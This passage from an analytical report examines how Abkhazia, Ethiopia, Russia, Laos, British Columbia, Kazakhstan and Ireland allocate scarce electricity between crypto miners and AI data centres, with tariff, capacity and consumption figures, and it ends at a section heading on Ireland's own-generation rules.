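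Mining had probably been much larger before. In 2020 power engineers blamed miners for about 30% of consumption. Abkhazia has since cut its annual use from 3 billion to 2.4 billion kWh, an average fall of 68 MW. If miners accounted for the whole fall, they once used about 110 MW, roughly a third of the earlier total and close to the engineers' estimate. Some of the fall must have come from new meters and stricter billing, so 110 MW is an upper estimate. RUSI's *The Other Bitcoin Boom*, a December 2024 commentary from a British defence institute, also cites reports that mining had dropped steeply since 2023.

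The bans therefore seem to have removed the large farms and left the small ones. A 40 MW AI training site, which would use a seventh of Abkhazia's average supply, would be as vulnerable to such a ban as a large farm.

### Russian electricity as leverage

Russia's terms for supplying electricity have changed repeatedly, as shown in reports by Khashig, The Moscow Times, Caucasian Knot, JAMnews and Ekho Kavkaza. The last two rows come from Interfax's *Абхазия закупила в ноябре в России почти 10 млн кВт.ч электроэнергии* (2026) and Sputnik Abkhazia's *Экономия и модернизация* (2026).

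| Period | Terms of Russian supply |
|---|---|
| About 2019–2020 | 2.6 rubles per kWh |
| Early December 2024 | Market price, with most aid suspended |
| 23 December 2024 to 15 April 2025 | Free: 327 million kWh, then a further amount |
| October to December 2025 | Market price; Abkhazia spent 670 million rubles |
| January and February 2026 | Free, after talks in Moscow |
| November 2026 | About 10 million kWh for 90 million rubles, or 9 rubles per kWh |
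| Early 2027 (planned) | About 154 million kWh free |

The mining bans look like domestic decisions. Abkhaz governments announced them in response to blackouts, and Russia does not appear to have asked for any of them. Russia's pressure in late 2024 concerned the investment agreement, but withholding money when the reservoir was low turned a bad winter into an emergency, which made the mining ban a higher priority for parliament.

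That pressure fell on everyone. When the money stopped, every household lost power for more than nine hours a day, while miners could carry on at night. Free electricity spared Abkhazia from choosing between its miners and everyone else, so mining could continue with few blackouts for the public. Russia might have done more by stopping the mining machines at the border. Alper reports that Abkhaz officers periodically caught smugglers bringing them over from Russia, while Russia was preparing regional mining bans of its own.

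The RUSI commentary, by contrast, argues that mining in Abkhazia, Transnistria and the occupied Donbas serves the Kremlin by turning spare energy into money that is hard to trace. Most of its evidence concerns Transnistria, a breakaway part of Moldova, where it names investors with Russian connections. Its only evidence for Abkhazia is the low price of power and the use of Russian imports. Hundreds of small, locally run farms are a poor fit for a scheme directed from Moscow, although one or two of the former large farms might have been part of a similar scheme.

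Abkhazia had no scheduled blackouts in early 2026 because of the free electricity, and its energy minister expects none in the coming winter. The water at Inguri was 50 metres higher in November 2026 than a year before, so a winter without blackouts would not show that the mining ban was working. Metering may do more than the bans have. By November 2026 the company had installed about 63,000 meters, covering 65% of its customers, and had collected 2.5 billion rubles that year, up from 1.8 billion in 2025.

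Dzhindzholia warned that covering the whole annual shortage with Russian electricity at commercial prices would cost 3 to 3.5 billion rubles. He said Chernomorenergo will not be able to pay that much if Russia gives no free power in 2027 and 2028.

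## Ethiopia, Russia, Laos and British Columbia: rationing by type of user

Ethiopia, Russia, Laos and the Canadian province of British Columbia all put crypto mining below other users when allocating scarce electricity. Laos and British Columbia also said where AI data centres rank.

| Government | Who lost supply | Who kept it | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Crypto mines, which received 23% of their contracted power in August 2026 | Households, Ethiopian industry and neighbouring countries | Little water was reaching the dams, and the public comes first |
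| Russia | Miners in the banned regions, until 2031 or 2032 | Everyone else, including data centres that do not mine | Mines could cause a shortage of capacity |
| Laos | Crypto mines, in stages, with supply due to end by early 2026 | Industry and AI data centres | Mining adds little to the economy |
| British Columbia | New crypto mines | Existing mines, ordinary industry, and AI and other data centres up to a cap | Mining uses a lot of power and creates few jobs |

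### Ethiopia cuts its best customers

Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP), the state power producer, sold electricity to miners for about 3.2 cents per kWh. Nearly all the mining companies are foreign, and many came from China after its 2021 ban, according to Il Post's *L'Etiopia sta staccando la corrente alle aziende che estraggono criptovalute* (2026). By September 2026 EEP had contracts with 39 of them, and 31 were operating.

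Mining made up a far larger share of demand in Ethiopia than in Iran or Kosovo. It was projected to use more than 8 billion kWh in 2025, or 30% of the country's total, according to an energy outlook on the Danish Energy Agency's website. That is an average load of just over 900 MW. 2merkato's *Ethiopian Electric Power Generates Over Birr 75 Billion in Revenue* reports a similar share for the year to July 2025, when miners took 27% of domestic supply, or about 7.4 billion kWh.

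Capital Newspaper's *El Niño drought threatens Ethiopian power supply to crypto miners* (2026) gives a higher figure, nearly a third of installed capacity when the mines are fully running. That would be more than 3,200 MW, almost as much as all of Ethiopia's power plants produce on average. The article probably reports a third of output as a third of capacity.

Miners paid EEP 50.37 billion birr, or about $300 million, in the year to July 2026. No other type of customer paid more, according to *Ethiopia Cuts Power Supply to Data Mining Firms by 75%, CEO Reveals* (Yaregal, 2026). Capital Newspaper puts the miners' share of EEP's revenue at 35%, and Il Post puts it at 30%. The miners also paid in dollars, which Ethiopia needs for fuel and other imports.

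Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP) had agreed to deliver 98% of the power it contracted to miners, but it cut supply to 75% and then to 50%. On 28 August 2026, its chief executive, Ashebir Balcha, announced that the company was delivering about 23%. Hydropower provides about 95% of Ethiopia's electricity, and the flow of water into the reservoirs had fallen by about 20%.

Ashebir called mining and electricity exports "secondary priorities", behind the public and domestic industry. Miners had complained, but he said EEP would not restore their supply "while leaving our people in the dark".

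The country had not yet run out of power. EEP generated 7.57 billion kWh between July and September 2026, according to Capital Newspaper's *EEP’s power export revenue reaches $76.62 million in the first quarter* (2026). That was 5% below its target but slightly more than in an average quarter of 2024–25. EEP was saving water for the dry months, when low reservoirs also reduce how much each turbine can produce.

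The cut in mining roughly matched the expected loss of power. Losing 20% of the water would eventually reduce Ethiopia's average output by roughly 650 MW, and reducing a 900 MW mining load from 98% to 23% of its contracted power saves about 690 MW. The match is approximate because reservoirs carry water over between seasons. Still, EEP could cover most of the expected loss by restricting 31 companies whose location and consumption it knew, whereas Iran and Kosovo could not have ended their shortages even by closing every mine.

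### What a contract with EEP was worth

The miners' contracts gave them little protection on price or supply. Kal Kassa, an industry advocate, told Addis Fortune that miners had expected no tariff increase for five years, although a clause allowed changes for financial reasons. In October 2025, EEP told them that the average rate would rise to 4 cents that December, 5 cents in July 2026 and 6.5 cents in July 2027.

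The new tariff also gives customers a discount when water is short and EEP delivers less power than expected. If EEP delivers only 60% to 69% of the expected power, a customer on the 5-cent rate pays 4.125 cents for each kWh it receives. The discount does not compensate miners for idle machines.

Whether a miner loses from such a cut depends on hashprice. At the hashprice of 30 November 2026, an average machine earned 5.4 cents per kWh. With full supply at 5 cents, the miner would have kept 0.4 cents per kWh. With 65% of that supply at 4.125 cents, the miner would have kept about 0.8 cents for each kWh originally promised, so the smaller supply would have been worth more. Two months earlier, when an average machine earned 8.4 cents, the same cut would have reduced the miner's margin from 3.4 cents to 2.8.

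EEP had more to lose, because limiting miners to 23% of their supply for a whole year would cut roughly $230 million from the $300 million they had been paying, at unchanged prices. In July to September 2026, as supply was falling in stages, "technology companies" paid about 6.5 billion birr, around half the miners' quarterly average for the previous year, even though the tariff had just gone up.

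These payments did not give miners priority over households, but their size may explain why EEP reduced miners' supply in steps and stopped at 23%. Kazakhstan, which complained that it earned practically nothing from mining, went straight from partial cuts to a full cutoff.

Even before the drought, EEP had also decided to end the business. In August 2025 Ashebir said that the company would sign no more mining contracts and intended to discontinue the existing ones, according to The Energy Mag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* (2025). He described mining as a temporary way to earn foreign currency. The authorities had stopped issuing licences in March 2025, leaving nearly 20 companies waiting. Because EEP already planned to give up the income from mining later, the 2026 cut doesn't clearly show whether a state would cut power to a customer it wants to keep.

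### Exports kept flowing

EEP treated exports and mining differently, although Ashebir had put them in the same category. A company spokesman, Moges Mekonnen, told Capital Newspaper in September that EEP might end the miners' contracts if the drought got worse. The company still meant to honour its export contracts with neighbouring countries. Exports took 9% of generation in July to September 2026, up from 7% in 2024–25.

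Money is a possible reason, because neighbouring countries probably paid about 5.7 cents per kWh, more than most miners did. That estimate counts only $39 million of the $76.62 million that EEP reported as export revenue for the quarter, since the rest was probably miners' dollar payments. EEP also said that exports made up 21% of its total revenue of 31 billion birr, which is $39 million at about 168 birr to the dollar, the rate implied by the miners' payments. The technology companies' 6.5 billion birr comes to another $39 million. Breaking an export contract would also have meant a dispute with another government.

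Nearly half of Ethiopians have no electricity supply, and most of them need new lines before they can use any power freed by restricting miners. The Danish Energy Agency's outlook suggested other uses for that power, including exports and electric pumps to replace diesel ones on farms.

### BitFuFu considers leaving

BitFuFu, a foreign crypto miner listed on Nasdaq, agreed in October 2024 to buy most of an Ethiopian firm with an 80 MW site. It paid the sellers $4.1 million and installed about 13,700 machines, but never completed the purchase. On 28 September 2026 the site's power supplier gave the Ethiopian firm ten days to pay its overdue bills and threatened to seize its assets, according to Capital Newspaper's *BitFuFu evaluates terminating $4.1M Ethiopian bitcoin mining deal amid power dispute* (2026). BitFuFu said it might cancel the deal, start arbitration and demand its machines back.

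The machines are old Antminer S19 models with a combined book value of $1.74 million, about $127 each. At an efficiency of 30 J/TH, they would have earned around 5.6 cents per kWh at the beginning of October 2026 and 3.6 cents by the end of November. If the site pays EEP's average rate of 5 cents, it would now lose money on every kWh even with full supply. The higher tariff and the fall in hashprice may drive out owners of old machines even if the rains return.

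### Where AI fits in Ethiopia's categories

Ethiopia has wanted AI computing for several years but has not said what priority AI would have for electricity in a shortage. Addis Fortune's *Data Hubs Fuel State Power Seller's Revenues Engine* (2024) reports that in May 2024 Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP) said it was selling to data centres in general, not only to crypto miners. The government's strategy, *Digital Ethiopia 2030* from the Office of the Prime Minister, includes building AI computing capacity.

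A deal announced in February 2024 shows how easily crypto mining and AI training can be described together. *Ethiopia to set up data centre amid bitcoin mining surge* (The EastAfrican, 2024) reported that Ethiopia's state investment company had signed a preliminary agreement for "data mining and artificial intelligence training operations". The company first named its partner as a subsidiary of Hong Kong's West Data Group and gave the value as $250 million, then deleted both details. By late 2025 Addis Fortune was listing West Data, with a $250 million deal from 2024, among the country's three biggest mining investors. If this is the same project, the AI part has either not appeared or attracted very little notice.

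An AI developer that signed the same kind of contract might fall into the same customer category as the miners. It could argue that it belonged with domestic industry, but a foreign company training a model for users abroad would have a weak case, because EEP puts Ethiopian households and factories first and such a site would serve neither.

### Russia bans an activity, not a load

Russia legalised mining in 2024. Companies and sole traders must join a register kept by the Federal Tax Service, while other individuals may mine without registering if they use no more than 6,000 kWh a month, according to Interfax's *Russian government approves requirements for currency miners and mining infrastructure operators* (2024). That limit equals a constant load of 8.2 kW, enough to run two modern machines.

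A decree of December 2024 then banned mining in ten Russian regions from 1 January 2025 until 15 March 2031, and in parts of three more during the winter peak, according to Acsour, a business services firm. Two of those three, Buryatia and the Trans-Baikal Territory, moved to a year-round ban in April 2026. Acsour's *Five-Year Mining Ban in Buryatia and Trans-Baikal Region* says the year-round ban covers 19 districts in Buryatia and 14 in the Trans-Baikal Territory, including both regional capitals.

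On 15 August 2026 the government extended the policy to Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of the Kursk region, where mining is banned until 31 December 2032. The Energy Ministry said that connecting energy-intensive mines could leave these areas short of capacity, according to Interfax's *Russian govt to introduce ban on cryptocurrency mining in Moscow region* (2026). The ministry was trying to prevent a shortage, whereas Kazakhstan and Kosovo acted after theirs had begun.

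Regional officials estimated that mining was using 1,000 MW, according to The Block's *Russian decree bans crypto mining across Moscow region through 2032* (2026). That is about as much as all of Kazakhstan's mines probably used in 2021. Officials who wanted a ban had a reason to choose a high figure, so the estimate needs better evidence to support it.

The bans apply to mining digital currency and taking part in a mining pool, so an ordinary data centre needs no exemption. Russian law defines mining by its purpose, as computing that creates digital currency or earns it as a reward. The title of the rule on small miners, as the Supreme Court of Russia (2025) gives it, also refers only to a limit on electricity used for mining, not other computing.

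Inspectors can usually recognise a mine by its machines, because ASIC miners can only mine. Graphics processors are harder to classify because they can mine some currencies and also train AI models. To tell which they are doing, an inspector would need to check the software, the network traffic or the owner's income. A 50 MW AI site would strain a substation as much as a 50 MW mine, but the mining ban would not block its connection. The network company could still refuse to connect it for lack of capacity.

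The length of Russia's bans also suggests that the government was judging mining itself as well as the state of the grid. Iran reconnects its licensed miners each September, but the Russian bans run for more than six years, even if new power plants open sooner. A government commission can shorten or change the bans if demand for power changes, according to Engadget's *Russia bans crypto mining in multiple regions, citing energy concerns*. So far, the changes in Buryatia and the Trans-Baikal Territory have made the bans there stricter.

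Mining had some value to the Russian state. Abay (2026) notes that cryptocurrency became popular in Russia because of Western financial sanctions, and that in 2024 the central bank began a programme for exporters and importers to use it in foreign payments. The government kept this benefit, because miners may still work in regions without a ban.

### Laos prefers industry and AI

Laos exports most of its hydropower and can run short at home in the dry season. It invited crypto miners in 2021, when it had more electricity than it could sell. Supply to them peaked at about 500 MW in 2021 and 2022 and had dropped to about 150 MW by October 2025. The deputy energy minister, Chanthaboun Soukaloun, told Reuters that month that the government planned to end the supply by the first quarter of 2026.

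He said mining created little value compared with industrial and commercial customers. Laos wanted to use the electricity for AI data centres, metal refining and electric vehicles instead. It is unclear whether the last mines lost their supply on schedule, but most of the reduction had happened before the announcement.

The preference for AI is harder to assess. The minister was describing customers that Laos hoped to supply, and he listed three quite different uses together. He did not say which would lose power first if the reservoirs were low again. Laos had also welcomed miners when it had power to spare.

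### British Columbia puts a cap on AI

British Columbia restricted crypto mining before it had connected most of the customers. In December 2022 the province told BC Hydro, its publicly owned utility, to suspend new connections for crypto mining for 18 months. Companies had proposed 21 projects that needed 1,403 MW in total. The government said mines use large amounts of electricity and create very few local jobs. The forestry company Conifex, which had planned crypto mines, challenged the decision in court and lost in 2024.

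The province later extended the suspension, and in October 2025 it announced that it would make the ban permanent. Unlike miners in Ethiopia, those already connected could keep the power they were using, but they could not expand.

Under the same announcement, BC Hydro is to offer 300 MW to AI projects and 100 MW to other data centres every two years, and developers have to compete for it. Metal mines, sawmills, factories and gas projects do not have to compete. AI therefore ranks above crypto mining in British Columbia but below ordinary industry. The 400 MW on offer is less than a third of what the crypto miners had requested, so the province may still turn many AI projects away even though it welcomes AI.

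### Do these rules favour AI?

Officials in British Columbia and Laos have said they prefer AI to mining, and Kazakhstan has since expressed a similar preference. But none of the four governments in this section kept a large AI site running while cutting off miners on the same grid. Ethiopia's utility dealt with miners as a group and has not said what it would do with an AI customer. Russia's bans do not cover AI because they apply to digital currency.

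British Columbia offers the best evidence of an actual preference for AI, since it had limited capacity and reserved some of it for AI. But it was deciding which new customers to connect, and turning them away is easier than disconnecting existing ones. A drought that forced BC Hydro to cut power to existing customers would be a harder test. Governments may also become less generous as AI sites multiply, and Ireland and Texas have already put limits on data centres.

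The reasons these governments gave for rejecting mining could also apply to some AI projects. A training site needs few permanent staff once it is built, and the finished model can generate revenue abroad. A developer could improve its chances of getting power by paying more, employing local people or reserving some computing for the host country. But payment alone may not be enough, since Ethiopia's miners paid hundreds of millions of dollars and still had lower priority for electricity than households, factories and foreign buyers.

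A government short of power must limit demand, but it can choose how. Ethiopia could have reduced exports or cut every customer's supply by the same percentage, and Russia could have limited all large new loads. Both governments restricted miners instead because they ranked mining low. An AI developer looking for cheap power would need to know how much spare electricity a country has and who would lose supply before the developer did. In Ethiopia, the developer might be the next to lose supply once the miners had gone.

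## Kazakhstan's AI data centres at Ekibastuz

Data Center Valley is a planned group of AI data centres beside GRES-1, one of the two large coal power stations at Ekibastuz. Most crypto miners left the town after the government cut off their power in 2022. The government wants the new site to reach 1,000 MW by 2029, about as much as all of Kazakhstan's miners probably used in 2021. At the end of November 2026 no part of the site was running, and the first building was due to open in June 2027.

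President Tokayev announced the project in January 2026 and called it a promising proposal that still needed assessment, according to *Kazakhstan plans to build data center valley in Pavlodar region* (Usmanova, 2026). Kazakhtelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company, will provide power, cooling and network connections. Its main partner is Firebird, an American company that builds AI data centres. Firebird's Kazakh unit is to finance the computing equipment, including processors from the US chipmaker NVIDIA. Customers would use the equipment to train and run AI models.

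The government wants to sell this computing abroad. Kazakhtelecom's chairman, Bagdat Mussin, describes the plan as turning Ekibastuz coal into "digital export revenue". The main attraction is electricity from 2.5 US cents per kWh, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan builds $5 billion AI data center hub in Ekibastuz*. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan's Power Deficit Complicates Its AI Ambitions* reports that tax breaks are also possible, as are "take-or-pay" contracts lasting between 10 and 20 years. A customer with such a contract has to pay for all the capacity it reserves, even if it leaves some of it idle.

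### The agreements with Firebird

In June 2026 the government announced a $10 billion package of agreements. The headline of its statement, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley*, lists NVIDIA as a signatory. Officials disclosed a cooperation agreement between Firebird and the AI ministry, and a binding term sheet between Firebird and a Kazakhtelecom subsidiary that covers technical and organisational work. Neither lists NVIDIA as a signatory. Firebird called the agreements a "foundation for future collaboration" and gave no investment figure, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Says $10 Billion AI Data Center Project Is Moving Into Deployment* (2026).

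Officials say the cluster will have 100,000 processors. Firebird's site in Armenia has 18 MW for more than 6,000 processors, or about 3 kW each. At that ratio, 100,000 processors would need nearly 300 MW, but Firebird's first building at Ekibastuz is planned for 164 MW, so some of the processors would probably have to wait for later buildings.

The size of the investment is also unclear. Profit.kz's *Жаслан Мадиев ознакомился с ходом строительства Data Center Valley в Экибастузе* gives the total as $10 billion in one paragraph and $5 billion in another. In November the AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, estimated investment of $115 billion over 20 years and export revenue of up to $3.1 billion a year. That revenue would total at most $62 billion over 20 years, so either the revenue estimate covers only part of the project or the investment would not pay for itself.

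### What is under construction

The planned size of the first phase has changed several times. In June the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, promised a 125 MW data centre in the first half of 2027 and another in 2028, according to the news agency Trend. By October the plan for the first phase was 215 MW, with a first building of 50 MW. In November Kazakhtelecom described three buildings totalling 304 MW, with 68 MW in the first.

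Some of these differences may depend on whether officials count only the computers or also the cooling. Officials also disagree about the completion date. The national government aims to reach 1,000 MW in 2029, but the Pavlodar regional government expects to add buildings until 2033, according to Zakon.kz's *Как в Экибастузе создают крупнейший цифровой кластер Центральной Евразии*.

The table uses the breakdown in Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan's Data Center Valley Targets 1 GW Capacity by 2029*.

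| Part of the project | Capacity (MW) | Status in November 2026 | Opening date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First building | 68 | Foundations under way | April–June 2027 |
| Firebird building | 164 | Excavation 70% complete | July–September 2027 |
| Third building | 72 | Planned | October–December 2027 |
| Gaw Capital, Boosteroid and Firebird | 480, possibly 620 | Preliminary agreements | By 2029 |
| Aleria, Energy Capital Global and China Energy | 240, possibly 420 | Negotiations | By 2029 |

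At the lower figures, the five parts total 1,024 MW, and builders have started on less than a quarter of that, 232 MW. Even the first building may be late. In August the plan was to finish its main structures by the end of 2026, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to commission first facility of Data Center Valley by June 2027*, but in early November crews were still working on foundations and steelwork.

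Mussin said in October that the whole 215 MW first phase was reserved. He has also said Firebird has service agreements with major global companies, which he has not named. Most of the reservation may be Firebird's own, since its 164 MW and the first building's 50 MW add up to 214 MW. On 25 November, Madiyev said Kazakhstan still needed to look for customers to use the processors, according to the Kazakh news site BAQ.KZ. "Reserved" therefore probably means developers have claimed the power, not that customers have bought all the computing.

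Other large companies are further from committing. Tokayev said Amazon and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had begun to join the project, but the form and size of their involvement are not public. Kazakhstan has also held talks with Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan in Talks With Global Tech Giants for Data Center Valley*.

### How large a load would it be?

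Kazakhstan used 124.6 billion kWh in 2025 and generated 123.1 billion, according to *Kazakhstan's Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water* (Kemelova, 2026). Peak demand reached a record 17,724 MW on 18 December. The table compares the project with these figures, assuming the sites run at full load all year.

| Load (MW) | Share of 2025 peak | Annual use (billion kWh) | Share of 2025 consumption |
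|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.5% |
| 304 | 1.7% | 2.7 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.6% | 8.8 | 7.0% |

A load of 304 MW is small compared with the peak, but over a year it would use more than the 1.5 billion kWh that Kazakhstan was short in 2025. National consumption rose by about 4.6 billion kWh that year, so the first phase would add as much consumption as roughly seven months of growth at that rate.

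The full project would be a much heavier burden on the grid, but it would arrive more slowly than the miners did in 2021. KEGOC, the grid operator, has at least two years' notice of the data centres' second phase and can refuse to connect it until there is enough power.

### The official forecast of a surplus

The Energy Ministry expects Kazakhstan to generate 134.1 billion kWh in 2027 and use 132.8 billion, a surplus of 1.3 billion. It forecasts a surplus of 4.8 billion kWh in 2028. These figures come from BAQ.KZ's *Казахстан рассчитывает избавиться от дефицита электроэнергии в 2027 году*, as does the ministry's 2026 generation forecast of 126.5 billion kWh. To meet these forecasts, generation would have to rise by 7.6 billion kWh in 2027 and another 9.3 billion in 2028, compared with a rise of about 5.2 billion in 2025.

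KEGOC separately forecasts a small surplus of capacity at peak demand in 2028 and a surplus of 2,800 MW in 2029, after setting aside the reserve needed to cover breakdowns, according to Trend's *KEGOC forecasts 5.6% annual power load growth as data centers expand*. It has given two figures for the 2035 surplus, about 5,000 MW and 5,900 MW. KEGOC's chairman, Nabi Aitzhanov, says these forecasts already include the data centres.

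An Energy Ministry balance, which the analysis firm S&P Global reproduced, is much less favourable. It shows a surplus of 1,278 MW in 2027 before subtracting the reserve, but a shortage of 2,366 MW afterwards. In 2029 Kazakhstan would still be 638 MW short, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Can Kazakhstan Power Its AI Ambitions?* (2026). The two forecasts for 2029 differ by about 3,400 MW, more than three times the planned size of Data Center Valley. This is probably because they assume different numbers of new plants, since KEGOC's surplus appears only if developers complete the planned projects.

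### Will the power plants be ready?

The government has promised 13,300 MW of new capacity by the end of 2029, but 5,900 MW of this is renewable and may produce little on a winter evening. When The Times of Central Asia asked about the programme in August, the ministry listed specific projects for only about 3,000 MW. Tatiana Lanshina, an analyst at the think tank Agora Energiewende, told the publication that such an old coal fleet and troubled grid could not change so quickly.

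Some plants are already late. The ministry has acknowledged schedule changes for a 926 MW gas plant in Turkestan and the 544 MW modernisation of a plant in Almaty. In his annual address on 28 October, Tokayev also criticised delays at Ekibastuz, although officials say the expansion of the town's GRES-2 station is on schedule. According to BAQ.KZ, he called the country's electricity output "catastrophically" insufficient for its plans, including the data centres.

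The largest new plant at Ekibastuz, the 2,640 MW GRES-3, will come too late for the first phase, as its four units are due between 2029 and 2032. In August Orda.kz said the project was in its active phase, but The Times of Central Asia reported that construction had not begun.

Pokidaev (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Targets End to Electricity Deficit by 2027* that the ministry plans to add 845 MW of capacity in 2027, of which 570 MW is renewable. The other 275 MW would fall slightly short of the demand from the first phase of the data centres. Kazakhstan will therefore depend on the 2,600 MW scheduled for 2026, some of which is late, and on keeping its old plants running.

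### The north–south line and the August blackout

On 14 August 2026 a blackout affected parts of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan. Some customers in Almaty lost power. KEGOC said the shutdown of two generators at the Toktogul hydropower plant in Kyrgyzstan had overloaded Kazakhstan's north–south line. Kyrgyzstan acknowledged that the shutdown came first but disputed that it had directly caused the outages elsewhere.

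Ekibastuz is at the northern end of that line, close to the power stations, so a similar failure would be less likely to black out the data centres than Almaty. The greater risk is to customers in the south. During one peak hour in December 2025, the south used about 4,400 MW but generated 2,250 MW, and most of the rest came from the north. Lanshina says the data centres may find enough electricity in the north, but that this could leave less for the south.

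KEGOC is building a line in the south that will raise transmission capacity by 440 MW in July 2027. This would help only if the north had power to send, and the first 304 MW of data centres would use northern power from the same year.

The site and the wider grid have other weaknesses. Kazakhtelecom has bought a 215 MW substation, enough for either of the first two buildings but not for all three. Officials say 300 MW is available at the site, but the regional government reports that the external supply scheme is still awaiting approval and that expansion will require more transformers. The energy minister puts wear at 52% for power plants and 65.7% for electricity networks, both lower than before, according to Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Expects Electricity Surplus Despite Data Center Valley Project, Officials Say*.

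Water looks like a smaller obstacle. The site is expected to use 2,300 cubic metres a day from the Satpayev Canal, which brings water from the Irtysh River. The cooling system is designed to circulate liquid coolant in a closed loop and release the heat through dry coolers, so it should not need a constant supply of fresh water. The Water Ministry sees no significant risk, but the government had not published an environmental assessment by August.

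### What happens if the plants are late?

The Energy Ministry gave The Times of Central Asia no contingency plan for construction delays. Kazakhstan could respond to delays by buying more electricity from Russia, which supplied 4.64 billion kWh in 2025. Covering the whole first phase with Russian electricity would raise those purchases by more than half and make an AI project built on American processors partly dependent on Russia for power.

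Kazakhstan could also cut off miners again, since most of them are entitled only to surplus domestic power. Licensed miners may use several times as much electricity as the data centres' first phase would, although not all of it comes from the grid's own plants. Miners who get part of the "strategic mining" quota would be harder to cut off, because they would have ten-year contracts with GRES-1, which will also supply the data centres.

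The government could also delay the second phase. This would be much easier than disconnecting a working data centre, because the 720 MW planned for that phase is still covered only by preliminary agreements and talks. Mussin has said the site will grow as customers confirm their demand, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan's First 50 MW Data Center to Launch in June 2027*. Late power plants are therefore more likely to delay Data Center Valley's growth to 1,000 MW than to shut its first buildings.

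The data centres might still lose power if the shortage were severe enough. A take-or-pay contract obliges the customer to pay, but it doesn't ensure that the grid has enough electricity to deliver. Contracts did not keep Ethiopia's miners supplied during the drought.

### How state sponsorship could protect the site

Data Center Valley has political support that most foreign miners lacked in 2021. Tokayev has promised to oversee it personally, and the prime minister regularly reviews construction. Tokayev has also called for the state to set aside land, reliable power and cooling for large data centres in advance, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan to develop coal-powered "data centre valley"*. In June officials said state-controlled Kazakhtelecom would contribute $1 billion. If the government cut the site's power, it would stop its own project and risk Kazakhtelecom's income.

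The government also plans to let other states store data in Kazakhstan and keep legal control over it, which would give officials a diplomatic reason to keep the computers running. The project already needs American support, because US limits on AI chip exports could stop it however much electricity Ekibastuz had. The US ambassador attended the June meeting with Firebird and NVIDIA.

Political protection can disappear, as it did in 2022 for miners connected with former president Nazarbayev's circle. Data Center Valley has a more formal place in state policy, but it is also closely associated with one president. Its protection would be strongest if it were already earning export revenue when a shortage came.

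### Who should pay for the grid?

Zhakyp Khairushev, managing director of Kazakhstan's national business chamber, told Orda.kz that investors should pay the full cost of their connections, network upgrades and backup capacity. He also warned against confusing spare capacity at one station with a national surplus. A direct line to GRES-1 gives a data centre access to an existing plant but adds no generation to the country's supply.

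The government is considering a "70/30" arrangement under which an investor who built or expanded a power plant could send up to 70% of the new capacity to large customers, with the rest going to the national grid. Supplying 304 MW to those customers would take about 434 MW of new capacity, leaving 130 MW for the grid. One investor has expressed interest in building a plant at Ekibastuz on these terms, but the published conditions for Data Center Valley do not require its users to pay for new generation.

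The data centres could probably afford to pay more for power. At 2.5 cents per kWh, running 304 MW all year would cost about $67 million. Madiyev forecast at least $3 billion in annual export revenue from Firebird's cluster alone. Even if he was far too optimistic, doubling the price of power would take only a small part of that revenue. At present, Kazakhstan buys electricity centrally and spreads the higher cost of new plants and imports among customers, though the ministry says household tariffs will remain stable.

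Dinara Berdigulova, a doctoral candidate at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed more detailed rules. In Qazinform's *Kazakhstan well positioned to become regional data center hub, says expert*, she recommends minimum bills, financial guarantees and exit fees, so that other customers do not pay for lines built for a data centre that closes. She also says officials should require proof of financing and a study of the effect on the grid before connecting a site larger than 50 to 100 MW. All three buildings in the first phase would meet the 50 MW threshold.

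Berdigulova also proposes cheaper electricity at night to encourage operators to move some AI training to those hours, though she notes that they cannot reschedule everything. This could help at the evening peak, but the discount would have to be very large. Madiyev's forecast implies that 304 MW of computing would earn more than a dollar per kWh, so saving a few cents on power would not justify leaving the processors idle during the day. Cheap night power would be more useful when the processors are not fully booked and some work can wait.

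### Public concern

Reports from 2026 describe public doubts about the project but no organised campaign against it. Yekaterina Sannikova, who lives in the regional capital, Pavlodar, told The Times of Central Asia that she could find no information about the site's water and electricity use or its effect on the local environment. She said her trust would depend on how open the project was. Zhuldyz Saulebetova, director of an air-quality group in Almaty, warned about the health effects of burning more coal.

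Household electricity supply has become the most visible concern. Journalists have pressed officials on it, and Madiyev promised on 25 November that the data centres would not leave residents short of power. He also said Ekibastuz and the surrounding region should receive social investment in return for the resources the project uses. Officials expect about 1,500 temporary construction jobs, but only 250 to 500 permanent ones.

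## Ireland and Texas: grid limits applied to data centres

Ireland and Texas have large data-centre industries and established regulators, so neither is a refuge for operators seeking cheap power. But both have held back new data centres to protect the grid, as Russia and British Columbia did with crypto mines. Ireland's energy regulator tightened the rules for new connections in 2021, and the governor of Texas stopped approvals in August 2026. Sites already running kept their power in both places.

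### Dublin's grid and the 2021 rules

Data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. They used more than all urban households combined, with an average load of about 875 MW. About 97% of the country's data centres are in Dublin, according to the law firm Matheson's summary of the current rules, *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). The strain therefore falls mostly on one part of the network.

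In November 2021 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider whether the site was in an area already short of grid capacity, as Dublin was. The CRU had rejected a moratorium as inappropriate and contrary to government policy. The law firm William Fry says the criteria were so strict that they had the same effect as a moratorium.

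The table gives the CSO's figures for data centres before and after the change.

| Year | Data centres' use (billion kWh) | Increase on previous year | Share of national use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.03 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4.01 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5.27 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6.34 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6.97 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7.66 | 10% | 23% |

Data centres' electricity use rose by 91% in the four years after the new rules and accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in national consumption, so the rules did not stop growth in the short term. Most of the increase probably came from sites that already had connection agreements and were still being built or filled with computers. Growth slowed noticeably from 2023, which is consistent with a rule that blocked new agreements but left old ones in place, though other causes may have contributed.

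### Ireland's rules on own generation

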